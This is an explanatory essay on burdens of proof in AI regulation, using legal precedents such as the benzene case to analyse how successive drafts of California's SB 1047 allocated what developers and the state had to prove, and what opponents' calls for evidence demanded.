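# Calls for evidence-based AI policy and the burden of proof

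## What a burden of proof is and who carries it when a law is made

Evidence-based AI policy is the position that strongly binding rules on artificial intelligence should rest on strong evidence of the risks they address. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, an AI safety bill in California, argued that strong AI laws should wait for such evidence, and a group of prominent academics argued much the same. The position sounds hard to oppose, since almost nobody defends making policy without evidence, but the evidence is sometimes incomplete when somebody has to decide. The side with the burden of proof then loses because it has not proved its case. A call for more evidence can move that burden to the other side, or change what the side carrying it must prove. It may also do neither, and only repeat what legislators hear about every new regulation. Most of the terms used to distinguish these effects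 come from the courts.

### Burdens, standards and defaults

A burden of proof is the duty to show that a claim is true, and a party that fails to do so loses to the other side. Lawyers distinguish two duties that are often called by this name. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

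A job-discrimination suit in a US court shows the difference between the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. A woman claims that her employer refused to promote her because of her sex. She must first bring enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The employer must then produce evidence of another reason, such as the successful candidate's better qualifications, but does not have to convince the judge that this was the real reason. The woman must then persuade the judge that discrimination explains the decision. The burden of production passes to the employer for one step, but the woman carries the burden of persuasion throughout, so she loses if the judge finds the two accounts equally likely.

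The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. In most civil suits, the claimant has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. A criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so evidence that would win a civil suit can easily be too weak to convict. The default is what happens when neither side meets the standard. In the discrimination suit, the employer's decision stands. For a new AI model, the default might be that the developer may release it or must hold it back.

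Anyone reading a rule, or a demand that a rule should wait, can get most of this out of it with five questions:

1. Who must show something?
2. What claim must they show?
3. To what standard?
4. By when?
5. What happens if they do not show it?

In the discrimination suit, the employee must prove by the end of the trial that her sex more likely than not explains the employer's decision. If she fails, the decision stands. Timing is easy to overlook. A company that must prove a product safe before selling it faces a very different rule from one that is liable for injuries afterwards, even if both rules depend on the same scientific facts.

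The questions also help identify what an amendment or argument has changed. Take a law under which a regulator must show that a chemical is dangerous before restricting it. A proposal that chemicals should "count as safe until the regulator shows otherwise" is a restatement, which changes only the words. If animal studies used to suffice and the regulator must now point to human illness, that is a reformulation, which changes the claim, the standard or the timing without changing who carries the burden or what the default is. A law that made the manufacturer prove safety before selling anything would be a shift, which changes who carries the burden or what the default is.

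These three terms are working labels, not legal terms. Lawyers use "shift" more loosely. They would say that the burden shifts to the employer in the discrimination suit, although only the duty to produce evidence moves. We don't call that a shift here, because the employee still loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A reformulation leaves the burden with the same party, but it is not necessarily a milder change than a shift. A regulator who has to prove danger with certainty will restrict very little, and the manufacturer will be about as free as if the regulator had no power.

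### What a legislature has to prove

A US legislature does not have to produce evidence in court to justify an ordinary economic law. The leading example is *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a dispute about rooftop satellite dishes. Congress had required cable television systems to obtain a franchise from local government, but exempted systems that served only buildings under common ownership or management and did not use public rights-of-way. Operators who wired separately owned buildings to a single dish argued that the distinction was irrational. A federal appeals court told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates cable, to supply facts that would justify it. The FCC replied that it knew of no considerations beyond those that one of the appeals judges had already suggested. The court dismissed that judge's reasoning as "a naked intuition" and struck down the requirement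 for these operators.

The Supreme Court reversed without any new evidence. Justice Thomas wrote for the Court that a law of this kind survives if "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" could give it a rational basis, and he gave some examples. Tenants under one landlord might need less protection because they could bargain with the operator through the landlord. On a block of separately owned buildings, the first operator to install a dish could connect the neighbours for the cost of a few feet of cable, undercut any rival and charge monopoly prices. Thomas said it did not matter whether Congress had thought of any of this, or even whether the assumptions were correct, as long as they were arguable. In its official summary of the decision, the Court put the burden on the challengers, who must "negate every conceivable basis" for the law, and said that legislative choice "may be based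 on rational speculation".

The rule covers social and economic policy made by state legislatures as well as Congress, but not laws that draw suspect lines or infringe fundamental rights. The cable operators had also argued that the law discriminated on the basis of speech, which would have called for a stricter test, and the Court left that argument to the lower court. A developer who challenged an AI law as a restriction on speech would be asking for the same stricter test. Some judges also find the ordinary test too weak. Justice John Paul Stevens thought that review of this sort was "tantamount to no review at all," though he agreed with the result in *Beach*.

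### What an agency has to prove

Agencies, by contrast, have only the powers that a statute gives them, and the statute may require them to show certain facts before they act. Thirteen years before *Beach*, the Supreme Court decided what the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, must show before tightening a limit on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high exposures. OSHA had cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It had good evidence of harm well above the old limit, including a study that found seven excess leukemia deaths among about 600 workers over 25 years. The evidence of harm at ten parts per million was "sketchy at best," according to the Court's lead opinion.

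OSHA's policy was to presume that no level of exposure to a cancer-causing substance was safe unless there was clear proof of a safe level, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. An industry witness calculated that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years in a workforce of about 30,000, but OSHA declined to rely on the estimate. OSHA estimated that the new standard would require about $266 million in capital spending, and the economic breakdown suggested that it would reduce exposure for about 35,000 employees.

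Justice Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, concluded that OSHA had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Whoever proposes a rule ordinarily has to prove the need for it. Congress had shifted that burden in some laws on toxic substances, but not in this one. OSHA therefore had to show, with substantial evidence, that long-term exposure at the old limit "more likely than not" posed a significant risk to health.

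| | OSHA's policy on carcinogens | Stevens's reading of the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who must show something? | Industry | OSHA |
| What claim? | A safe level of exposure exists | Exposure at ten parts per million poses a significant risk |
| To what standard? | Clear proof | More likely than not, on substantial evidence |
| By when? | Before OSHA sets the new limit | Before OSHA sets the new limit |
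| If they do not show it? | The limit falls to the lowest feasible level | The old limit stays |

The two columns differ in both who bears the burden of proof and what happens by default if the burden isn't met, so OSHA's policy shifted the burden. The policy failed because Congress had not authorised it.

The agency had warned that any other approach would force it to wait for workers to die. Stevens disagreed, and his answer matters for later arguments about AI because it shows that a regulator can be required to produce evidence of a risk without having to wait for deaths. OSHA could decide, in the first instance, what counted as a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a glass of chlorinated water plainly would not count, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing gasoline vapours would kill. OSHA did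 not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could adopt cautious assumptions supported by reputable scientists and err on the side of protecting workers too much. It could also set a looser limit, require monitoring and medical tests for exposures below it, and use the results to tighten the limit later if it proved inadequate.

Only three justices signed the passage about the burden. Justice Lewis Powell joined most of the opinion but not that part, though according to the Environmental Law Reporter he too thought that OSHA had failed to prove a significant risk at the old limit. Four justices dissented. The exact wording therefore has less legal authority than its fame suggests, but the requirement has had practical effects. According to a U.S. Department of Justice filing, the Secretary of Labor applied the test in 1985 to dust in cottonseed mills. The medical experts agreed that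 the dust was more than a nuisance and unanimously recommended medical surveillance, partly to protect susceptible workers and partly to gather evidence for an accurate estimate of the risk. The Secretary nonetheless found "not sufficient evidence of significant risk" that lower exposure limits could substantially reduce.

So a call for evidence addressed to a legislature is a political norm, not a legal rule. Legislators may find it wise, and voters may punish them for ignoring it, but no court will strike down an ordinary economic law because its sponsors lacked data. A legislature can, however, turn the norm into law by deciding what others must prove. The legal scholar Noah Sachs pointed out in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) that Congress has made opposite choices for drugs and industrial chemicals. A company may not sell a new drug until it satisfies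 the Food and Drug Administration that the risks are acceptable. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when Sachs wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict an industrial chemical. In his view, that requirement had crippled chemical regulation.

### Precaution, weak and strong

Environmental law has a doctrine for acting under uncertainty, called the precautionary principle. It has a weak form and a strong form, and people who argue about it often have different forms in mind.

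The best-known weak version dates from the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which 172 countries, including the United States, agreed that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This bears on the standard, one of the five questions, and is a reformulation compared with a demand for certainty. Whoever wants a rule may still have to make a case for it, but does not have to reach certainty.

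Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the best-known critique of the doctrine, accepts this weak form of it and calls it a truism. Sunstein thought it worth stating only because some people do insist on certainty before acting. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that until we are sure global warming is a problem, we should take no steps that cost anything. He suggested applying the weak form by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence controls.

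The strong form, by contrast, places the burden of proof on the proponent of a risky activity, as a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists declared in 1998 after meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. Sachs, who defends the strong form, defines it as a presumption that regulation should apply when an activity poses serious threats to health or the environment, even if scientists do not fully understand those threats. The proponent has to overcome that presumption. This shifts the burden where the law previously required the government to prove danger. Sunstein remarked of the Wingspread wording that "everything depends on what those with the burden of proof must show", so the severity of the shift depends on the second and third questions.

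Sunstein objected that the strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all," because precaution carries its own risks. Lengthy testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but some patients die waiting for good ones. A ban on nuclear power may push a country towards coal. Strict limits on arsenic may make tap water so expensive that households dig private wells, where the water can be worse. If anything that might cause harm must be blocked until someone proves it harmless, regulating an activity is as suspect as the activity itself, and so is doing nothing. Sunstein argued that people miss this because they look at one risk at a time, usually a new or vivid one, and overlook the dangers of guarding against it.

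Sachs replied that trade-offs are real but do not paralyse anyone. While the proponent gathers proof, the presumption can take the form of a warning label, a restriction on use or a partial prohibition rather than a full ban. The law can also make the proponent show that benefits exceed costs, so that the decision takes account of the trade-off and the company does the analysis. On the arsenic example, he argued that it is easy to suggest that households will turn to private wells, but regulators could hardly work out how many would do so, how dirty their wells would be and how ill they would get. If legislators have to quantify every such side effect first, they will never act, which Sachs called "paralysis by analysis".

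Sunstein and Sachs were partly arguing about different principles. Sunstein took the strong precautionary principle to cover any possible risk with a minimum of scientific plausibility, whatever the cost of regulating it, and his objection succeeds against that version. Sachs's version requires a serious threat and some credible evidence. A statute gives officials plenty of direction if it specifies the product, what must be shown about it, and the restriction that applies in the meantime. Drug approval laws do this, even though people die when approval is slow.

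The objection is still right that delay harms people, and this is as true of delayed regulation as of delayed products. A legislature that waits for proof is also choosing a risk. Neither form of the principle settles whether waiting or acting would be the worse mistake, because that depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### Four terms from the argument over AI

Demonstrated harm is harm that has already happened and been documented, not just predicted. In the benzene case, the leukemia deaths at high exposures were demonstrated harm. Deaths at ten parts per million were a prediction, and the dispute was about how much support that prediction needed.

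Marginal risk is the risk that an AI model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. If a model tells a would-be poisoner only what an ordinary search would turn up, its marginal risk is close to zero, however dangerous the information is. Proving marginal risk is therefore harder than proving that a model can give dangerous answers.

Pre-harm enforcement means penalties or orders that the state can impose before any damage occurs. An exposure limit allows this, because an employer can violate it even if no worker falls ill.

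Process regulation governs how developers work and what they document, whereas substantive regulation limits what they may do with their systems. OSHA's benzene standard had similar rules of both kinds. Employers had to keep measuring the air and offer medical examinations above half a part per million, and they had to reduce the concentration above one part per million. The litigation was about the one-part limit, and nobody in the case challenged the half-part level that triggered the other duties.

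## How the drafts of SB 1047 placed the burden

SB 1047 combined process and substantive regulation, much as the benzene standard did. It required developers of the largest AI models to document how they would keep those models safe, and it barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Going by the June draft and the dates in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), legislators amended it ten times before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A statement about "the bill" from that year may be true of only some versions, so a reader has to ask the five questions of each version separately.

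California law already made people liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill for an April hearing. Someone injured with the help of an AI model could sue the developer, but would have to prove carelessness after the fact. Before an injury, that law did not require the developer to show anyone anything. This is the baseline for judging whether a version of the bill shifted the burden.

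### Which models and harms counted

The February version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual computer calculations) or likely to perform about as well on standard tests. By June, legislators had dropped the performance test and also required the computing power to cost more than $100 million. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a limit on operations alone would have caught smaller companies as computing became cheaper. The final version also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the numbers of operations but not the dollar amounts.

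This threshold settled part of the burden of proof, because a model's size was enough to trigger the duties and the state did not have to show first that the particular model was dangerous. Nobody could have offered much evidence about particular models anyway. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

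The bill covered extreme harms, including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the same amount of damage from a model that acted on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human. A catch-all clause added threats of comparable severity.

Legislators also wrote a test of marginal risk into the bill from the start. In the February draft, a model had a "hazardous capability" only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. In the final version, harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Nathan Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he explained that harm would still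 count if a model pieced together obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon. Although every paper was public, an ordinary person could not have done the same.

### February: excluding danger before training

Under the February text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for what others might later do to the model, such as training it further or removing its safeguards. It then had to submit a certificate under penalty of perjury, with its reasons, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

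Developers of weaker models could easily make a positive determination if their model would score below an existing one on all the relevant tests, and the existing model either clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or already had a positive determination. A developer at the frontier could not make this comparison, and it could not test a model it had not yet trained.

A developer that could not make the determination could still go ahead, but it took on a long list of duties. It had to protect the model against theft, including by skilled and well-funded hackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent catastrophe if it did. The protocol had to name the tests and results that would be enough to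 rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

After training, the developer ran those tests and could then make the positive determination if the results allowed. Otherwise, it had to put safeguards in place before release and certify its compliance every year. The bill prohibited training or release only if an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm remained.

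So a developer that failed to show safety had to be careful, but did not automatically have to stop. Developers also did not have to convince anyone in advance that a model was safe, as drug companies do. They would have made that determination themselves and filed a certificate. If California's attorney general disagreed, he would have had to sue and prove his case, as claimants normally do, because the enforcement section did not reverse that rule. His job would have been easier if the developer had overlooked a risk, or a weakness in its testing, that certain others had already identified, including rivals with comparable models and the federal AI Safety Institute. The bill treated a determination made that way as unreasonable.

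The February text was still a shift from existing law. A developer that wanted to avoid the precautions had to show that its model was harmless, and doubt counted against the developer. The state could also punish a developer before any harm occurred. The attorney general had to sue if he had reasonable cause to believe that a developer was breaking the law. A court could then fine the developer up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for later violations. Oddly, the rule for injunctions was stricter, because a court could order a developer to stop, or to delete its model, only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

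### June: an exemption, and then none

During the spring, the positive safety determination became a "limited duty exemption". In the 5 June draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer "may" determine whether its model qualifies, where the February text had "shall". The substance changed little, since in both versions a developer could avoid most of the duties only by showing that its model had no hazardous capability.

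The same draft also changed the standard. To qualify, a developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, whereas before it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This was a reformulation, because the developer still carried the burden and faced the same duties if it failed. Several smaller changes also favoured developers. The attorney general could now choose whether to sue, courts would calculate fines from the cost of computing power alone, and there would be no fines for violations before 2026.

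On 18 June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed to remove the exemption. Developers would then have the full set of duties for every covered model. Even a developer whose model was plainly weaker than those already on the market would lose its easy way to avoid them, and it is hard to see how that would make the public safer.

But the claim also became easier to support. Instead of claiming that a model lacked a dangerous *capability*, developers now had to provide reasonable assurance that they would not produce one that posed an unreasonable *risk* of critical harm. Suppose a model knows enough biology to help someone make a pathogen, but its safeguards reliably prevent this. Those safeguards could make the risk acceptable under the committee's version, but they would not have helped the developer much under the exemption, which required the developer to allow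 for their removal.

In a less noticed change, the committee required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited outside auditor before releasing a covered model. The committee insisted that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime", which was accurate in the sense that no official would approve models. But a developer without a certificate could not lawfully release its model, so for the first time the default was that a model stayed unreleased until somebody outside the company had signed. Although the auditor would certify only compliance with the bill's requirements, not the model's safety, no other version of the bill put developers in a weaker position.

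### Did "reasonable assurance" demand near-certainty?

Opponents often said that SB 1047 would require developers to prove or guarantee that no possible use of their models could cause a catastrophe. A group of researchers at the California Institute of Technology called this "virtually impossible" in an open letter. Brookings agreed that nobody could meet such a standard, because researchers struggle to find out everything a large model can do, but pointed out that the bill did not set it. When the letter appeared, the bill's text already ruled out any need for full or practical certainty.

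Brookings was right about the wording. Its criticism fits the February phrase better, because excluding a possibility sounds demanding, even "reasonably". But the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by what it did not require, so a company reading the definition in June could learn that 100 percent confidence was unnecessary, but not whether 80 percent would be enough. Courts had hardly any precedents for interpreting the term, whereas they have applied "reasonable care" for hundreds of years.

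The claim itself was also hard to support, whatever the standard of proof. Under the early June draft, a developer seeking the exemption had to vouch that its model lacked certain abilities and would still lack them after strangers had modified it. Showing that a model lacks an ability takes much more testing than showing that it has one, especially when testers must anticipate the modifications other people might devise. Lowering the standard of proof only partly solves this problem. The critics were wrong to say that the bill required a guarantee, but they had reason to think that an honest developer might hesitate to sign.

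The threat of perjury made the signature more frightening, but while a developer who lied could have been prosecuted, an honest mistake carried little danger. Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. In California, though, perjury requires a person to state something as true while knowing that it is false, and Wiener replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury". By March the bill also protected developers who wrongly determined that a model was safe. They remained in compliance if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they had met the other duties, as the Senate Judiciary Committee explained.

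### Anthropic's proposal: liability after a catastrophe

Anthropic (2024), an AI company that the bill would have covered, proposed a different allocation of the burden in a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. It offered to support the bill if legislators replaced most pre-harm enforcement with liability for actual catastrophes. Companies would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but each would decide its contents. Before any harm, the state could act against a company that failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to it.

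Under this proposal, the state or a victim has to show after a catastrophe that a defective protocol contributed to it, presumably by the ordinary civil standard. If they fail, the developer pays nothing. This returns almost the whole burden of persuasion to the claimant, where existing law already placed it. The published protocol would make the claimant's task easier, because a court could compare the company's conduct with its promises and with its rivals' practices.

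Anthropic thought that AI systems were likely to become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and that companies did not have strong enough incentives to prevent it, but it was unsure which precautions would work. The company's leaders had spent months writing their own safety policy, which was less than a year old, and had still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. If the people who wrote this policy could not foresee how it would work, officials with no experience of building these models might well require the wrong things. Anthropic also thought that sceptics could accept its plan, because companies that did not believe in catastrophic risks could decline to guard against them "at their own peril".

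This is a good argument against letting officials set the content of the protocols in 2024, but a weaker one against the other duties that apply before any harm occurs. For example, a developer can record its tests, or let an auditor check whether it followed its own plan, before anyone knows which safeguards are best. People would also use such records to learn which safeguards are best.

### What liability can and cannot do

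Liability makes use of developers' knowledge of their own models, which is better than any agency's. A company that expects to pay for a disaster has reason to look for the cheapest effective way to prevent it, and it can change its methods as soon as it learns something, without waiting for a new regulation. A court can judge the company's conduct using the facts of an actual disaster, while a regulator has to rely on forecasts.

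A claimant can sue only after the harm has happened. That may be good enough for a data breach, where money can make up for most of the loss, but money cannot make up for mass casualties. Liability protects people from a catastrophe only by deterring the company beforehand, so its protection depends on how large a loss the company expects to bear.

A company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and a $50 million safeguard would eliminate that risk. The expected damage is $200 million, so the safeguard is well worth buying. A developer with $100 billion in assets would buy it, because it would have to pay for the damage itself. If a developer had only $2 billion, the damage would bankrupt it and leave the victims with most of the loss. Its own expected loss is 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million, so it would save money by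 not buying the safeguard.

Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) looked at which AI developers would be judgment-proof if a court held them liable for about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly would not be, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably would be. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors might give them the money but might also pull out. These figures are from 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. Both companies were growing very fast, so there is probably less reason for doubt about them now.

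Insurance could in principle make up the difference, and insurers might insist on safeguards before selling a policy. But Trout found that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. These exclusions overlap heavily with the catastrophes listed in SB 1047. Trout favours a law requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in such a law, although he says the company did not fund his research.

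Trout thought that the race for market share and the overconfidence of a young industry distort how much care developers take more than an inability to pay damages does. This is a problem for Anthropic's point about sceptics, because a rich company that does not believe in the risk will not be deterred by liability for it, even though other people also bear that risk. Liability works best on developers who can pay damages and are worried about the risk, but those developers need it least.

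Liability is still useful, because the largest developers can pay for a great deal of damage and build many of the most capable models. But liability after harm needs other measures alongside it for the companies and disasters it does not reach. Anthropic (2024) partly accepted this in a second letter on 21 August, in which it listed private regulators and insurance rules as other possible incentives.

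### August: reasonable care

Wiener adopted many of the company's suggestions in mid-August. The Assembly passed the result on 28 August and the Senate a day later. The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in injury cases. Reasonable assurance requires a developer to give grounds for believing that its model will not pose an unreasonable risk. Reasonable care instead concerns the developer's conduct, so a developer that takes every precaution a sensible person would take has met the standard, even if it cannot say with much confidence what its model will do.

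Courts would judge a developer's care partly by how good its protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar companies' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Brookings expected the change to reduce rigour about safety and increase legal certainty.

The Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury disappeared. Developers could now be fined only for a violation that caused death, injury, or property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had wanted liability to require a catastrophe, but under this wording one injury would be enough. The fines could still reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just above the threshold, that is about $10 million and $30 million, much less than the damage from a $500 million disaster,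 although the attorney general could also seek damages.

Most of the duties survived. Before training, a developer still had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and write a protocol. It now also had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full text on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the audit report, again with redactions. A senior executive had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and the company had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The committee's certificate was gone, so a bad audit would be public but would not by itself block a release.

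The bill also kept its substantive rule that a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Even a careful developer would break this rule by releasing a model whose risk was in fact unreasonable.

The table shows how the main versions of SB 1047 placed the burden. The first five rows cover what the developer had to show, and the last two cover what the state had to prove in court.

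| | February | 5 June | Committee version, 18 June | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must show something? | Developer | Developer that wants the exemption | Developer of any covered model | Developer of any covered model |
| What claim? | The model has no hazardous capability and is not close to one | The same | It will not produce a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | It has taken care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
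| To what standard? | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | "Reasonable assurance", short of practical certainty | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| By when? | Before training, or through tests afterwards | The same | Before training, and again before release | Before training, and again before release |
| If they do not show it? | Extra duties apply | Extra duties apply | The state may sue; from 2028, no release without an auditor's certificate | The state may sue |
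| What must the state prove for a fine? | A violation | A violation | A violation | A violation, and harm or an imminent threat |
| What must it prove for an injunction? | A violation, and harm or an imminent threat | The same | The same | A violation, and what California law requires for any injunction |

### How much had returned to the state

The last two rows changed in opposite directions. The February draft let the state seek fines before any harm, but required harm or an imminent threat for an injunction. By August, the bill required harm or an imminent threat for a fine and no longer set a special condition for injunctions. Brookings overlooked this change when it wrote that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. Anthropic read the final text more accurately, and complained that the attorney general could still enforce the entire bill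 by injunction before any harm, which it called "a vector for overreach". The complaint has some merit, but the power was limited because, as Calvin explained, Californian courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

After SB 1047 was amended, Anthropic thought that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and believed that companies like itself could manage the burden. It still disliked the 72-hour deadline and had wanted 15 days instead. It also worried that the state might use its authority over auditors to bring back detailed rules.

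To see who carried the burden of persuasion, suppose that a company has trained a covered model and the evidence about its risks is evenly balanced. Some tests suggest that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, others suggest that it would not, and experts are divided on whether the safeguards would hold.

Under the February text, the doubt would keep the company from making a positive safety determination, so it would have to take on the extra duties. It could still release the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained. If it neglected one of the duties, the state could have it fined without waiting for harm.

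Under the final version, the same company would have to publish its protocol, keep its test results, add safeguards and face an audit, even if every test had come out well. Doubt about the risk would not require it to hold the model back. If the attorney general thought the risk unreasonable, he would have to prove it in court, and he would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. If he proved it, he could ask for an injunction, but a fine would also require harm or an imminent threat.

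By the time Newsom vetoed the bill, the burden of persuasion had almost entirely returned to the state. Part of that change came in June, when the committee removed the exemption and with it the need to show that a model was harmless. The rest came in August, with the reasonable care standard and the new condition for fines. Developers still had the burden of production, and it had grown in one respect, because they now had to show their protocols and audits to the public as well as to the state.

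## What the calls for evidence asked to be shown

Opponents of SB 1047 kept asking for evidence even after its authors had handed most of the burden of persuasion back to the state, and Newsom asked for it again when he vetoed the bill. They did not all want the same evidence. Suppose that legislators are worried about AI models helping people to make biological weapons. They might hear any of these demands before they can pass a law:

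| Demand | What would meet it |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated harm | An attack in which a model helped the attacker |
| Marginal risk | A trial in which novices with a model get further than novices with a search engine |
| A grounded forecast | Measurements showing that each new model comes closer to a dangerous level of ability |
| Working tests and standards | A test that experts trust to tell a dangerous model from a safe one |
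| An effective remedy | Reasons to think that the proposed law would stop or slow attackers |

A trial could establish marginal risk before anyone is hurt, but it would not satisfy someone who wants evidence of actual harm. Proving a risk also doesn't show that a particular law would reduce it. Opponents often made several of these demands in the same letter, so supporters could meet one without meeting the others.

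### Demonstrated harm

NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, asked most plainly for evidence of past harm. In a letter asking Newsom for a veto, it called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical", because there were "no real-world examples" of people misusing AI models to cause mass casualties. If the lack of examples is a reason to reject a bill, it remains one until someone uses an AI model to cause mass casualties.

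In a letter to Wiener dated 7 August, Zoe Lofgren, a Californian and the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but thought that SB 1047 was mostly about "hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She found "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. "Demonstrable" could mean that a harm has already happened or that somebody could show it to be likely. Lofgren's examples, such as discrimination and misinformation, suggest she meant the first, since most were harms she thought people were already suffering.

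Wiener (2024) replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He denied that the bill was about human extinction and pointed out that the developers themselves acknowledged the risks it did address. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Another expert, who had tested one of the models intensively, said that such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago" to "quite good".

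The developers' acknowledgement is useful evidence, since companies rarely volunteer that their product may be dangerous while legislators are deciding whether to regulate it. But AI companies also benefit when investors think their models are powerful, and a "potential threat" could be very unlikely. Wiener had a good answer to anyone who thought the bill's supporters had made up the risk, but he could not satisfy those who wanted to see a harm that had already happened, because none had.

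Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, thought that supporters should not have to meet this demand. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) wrote that nobody claimed AI had caused mass casualties, and that the bill was meant to keep it that way. Bioengineering had not caused them either, but he did not think it should therefore go unregulated. He also rejected the complaint that the bill neglected more immediate harms, comparing it to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods. Wiener's letter listed nine other AI bills before the legislature that session, on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions.

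Lessig is right that lawmakers shouldn't wait for demonstrated harm before passing a law to prevent catastrophes, because the first such harm would be a catastrophe. But the evidence is weaker without it. OSHA could use leukemia deaths at high benzene exposures to estimate the risk at lower ones. Legislators in 2024 had no AI disasters to study, so they depended much more on tests and forecasts.

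### Working tests and standards

Lofgren's objection to the tests was better than her objection to hypothetical risks. She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standardised evaluation that could confirm with confidence that a model could cause a critical harm. A few days earlier, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had written to Wiener that auditors would have the same trouble (a16z, 2024). After the August amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another Californian Democrat in the House, still saw a "lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law at this time" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024).

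This is more a complaint about fairness than a demand for evidence of risk, since a model can be dangerous even if nobody has a good test for it. The complaint is that a company should not have to meet a standard nobody can measure. It is strong against the June draft, which made developers vouch for what their models would do. It is weaker against the final version, because a court would judge reasonable care by what a sensible developer could have done with the tests available.

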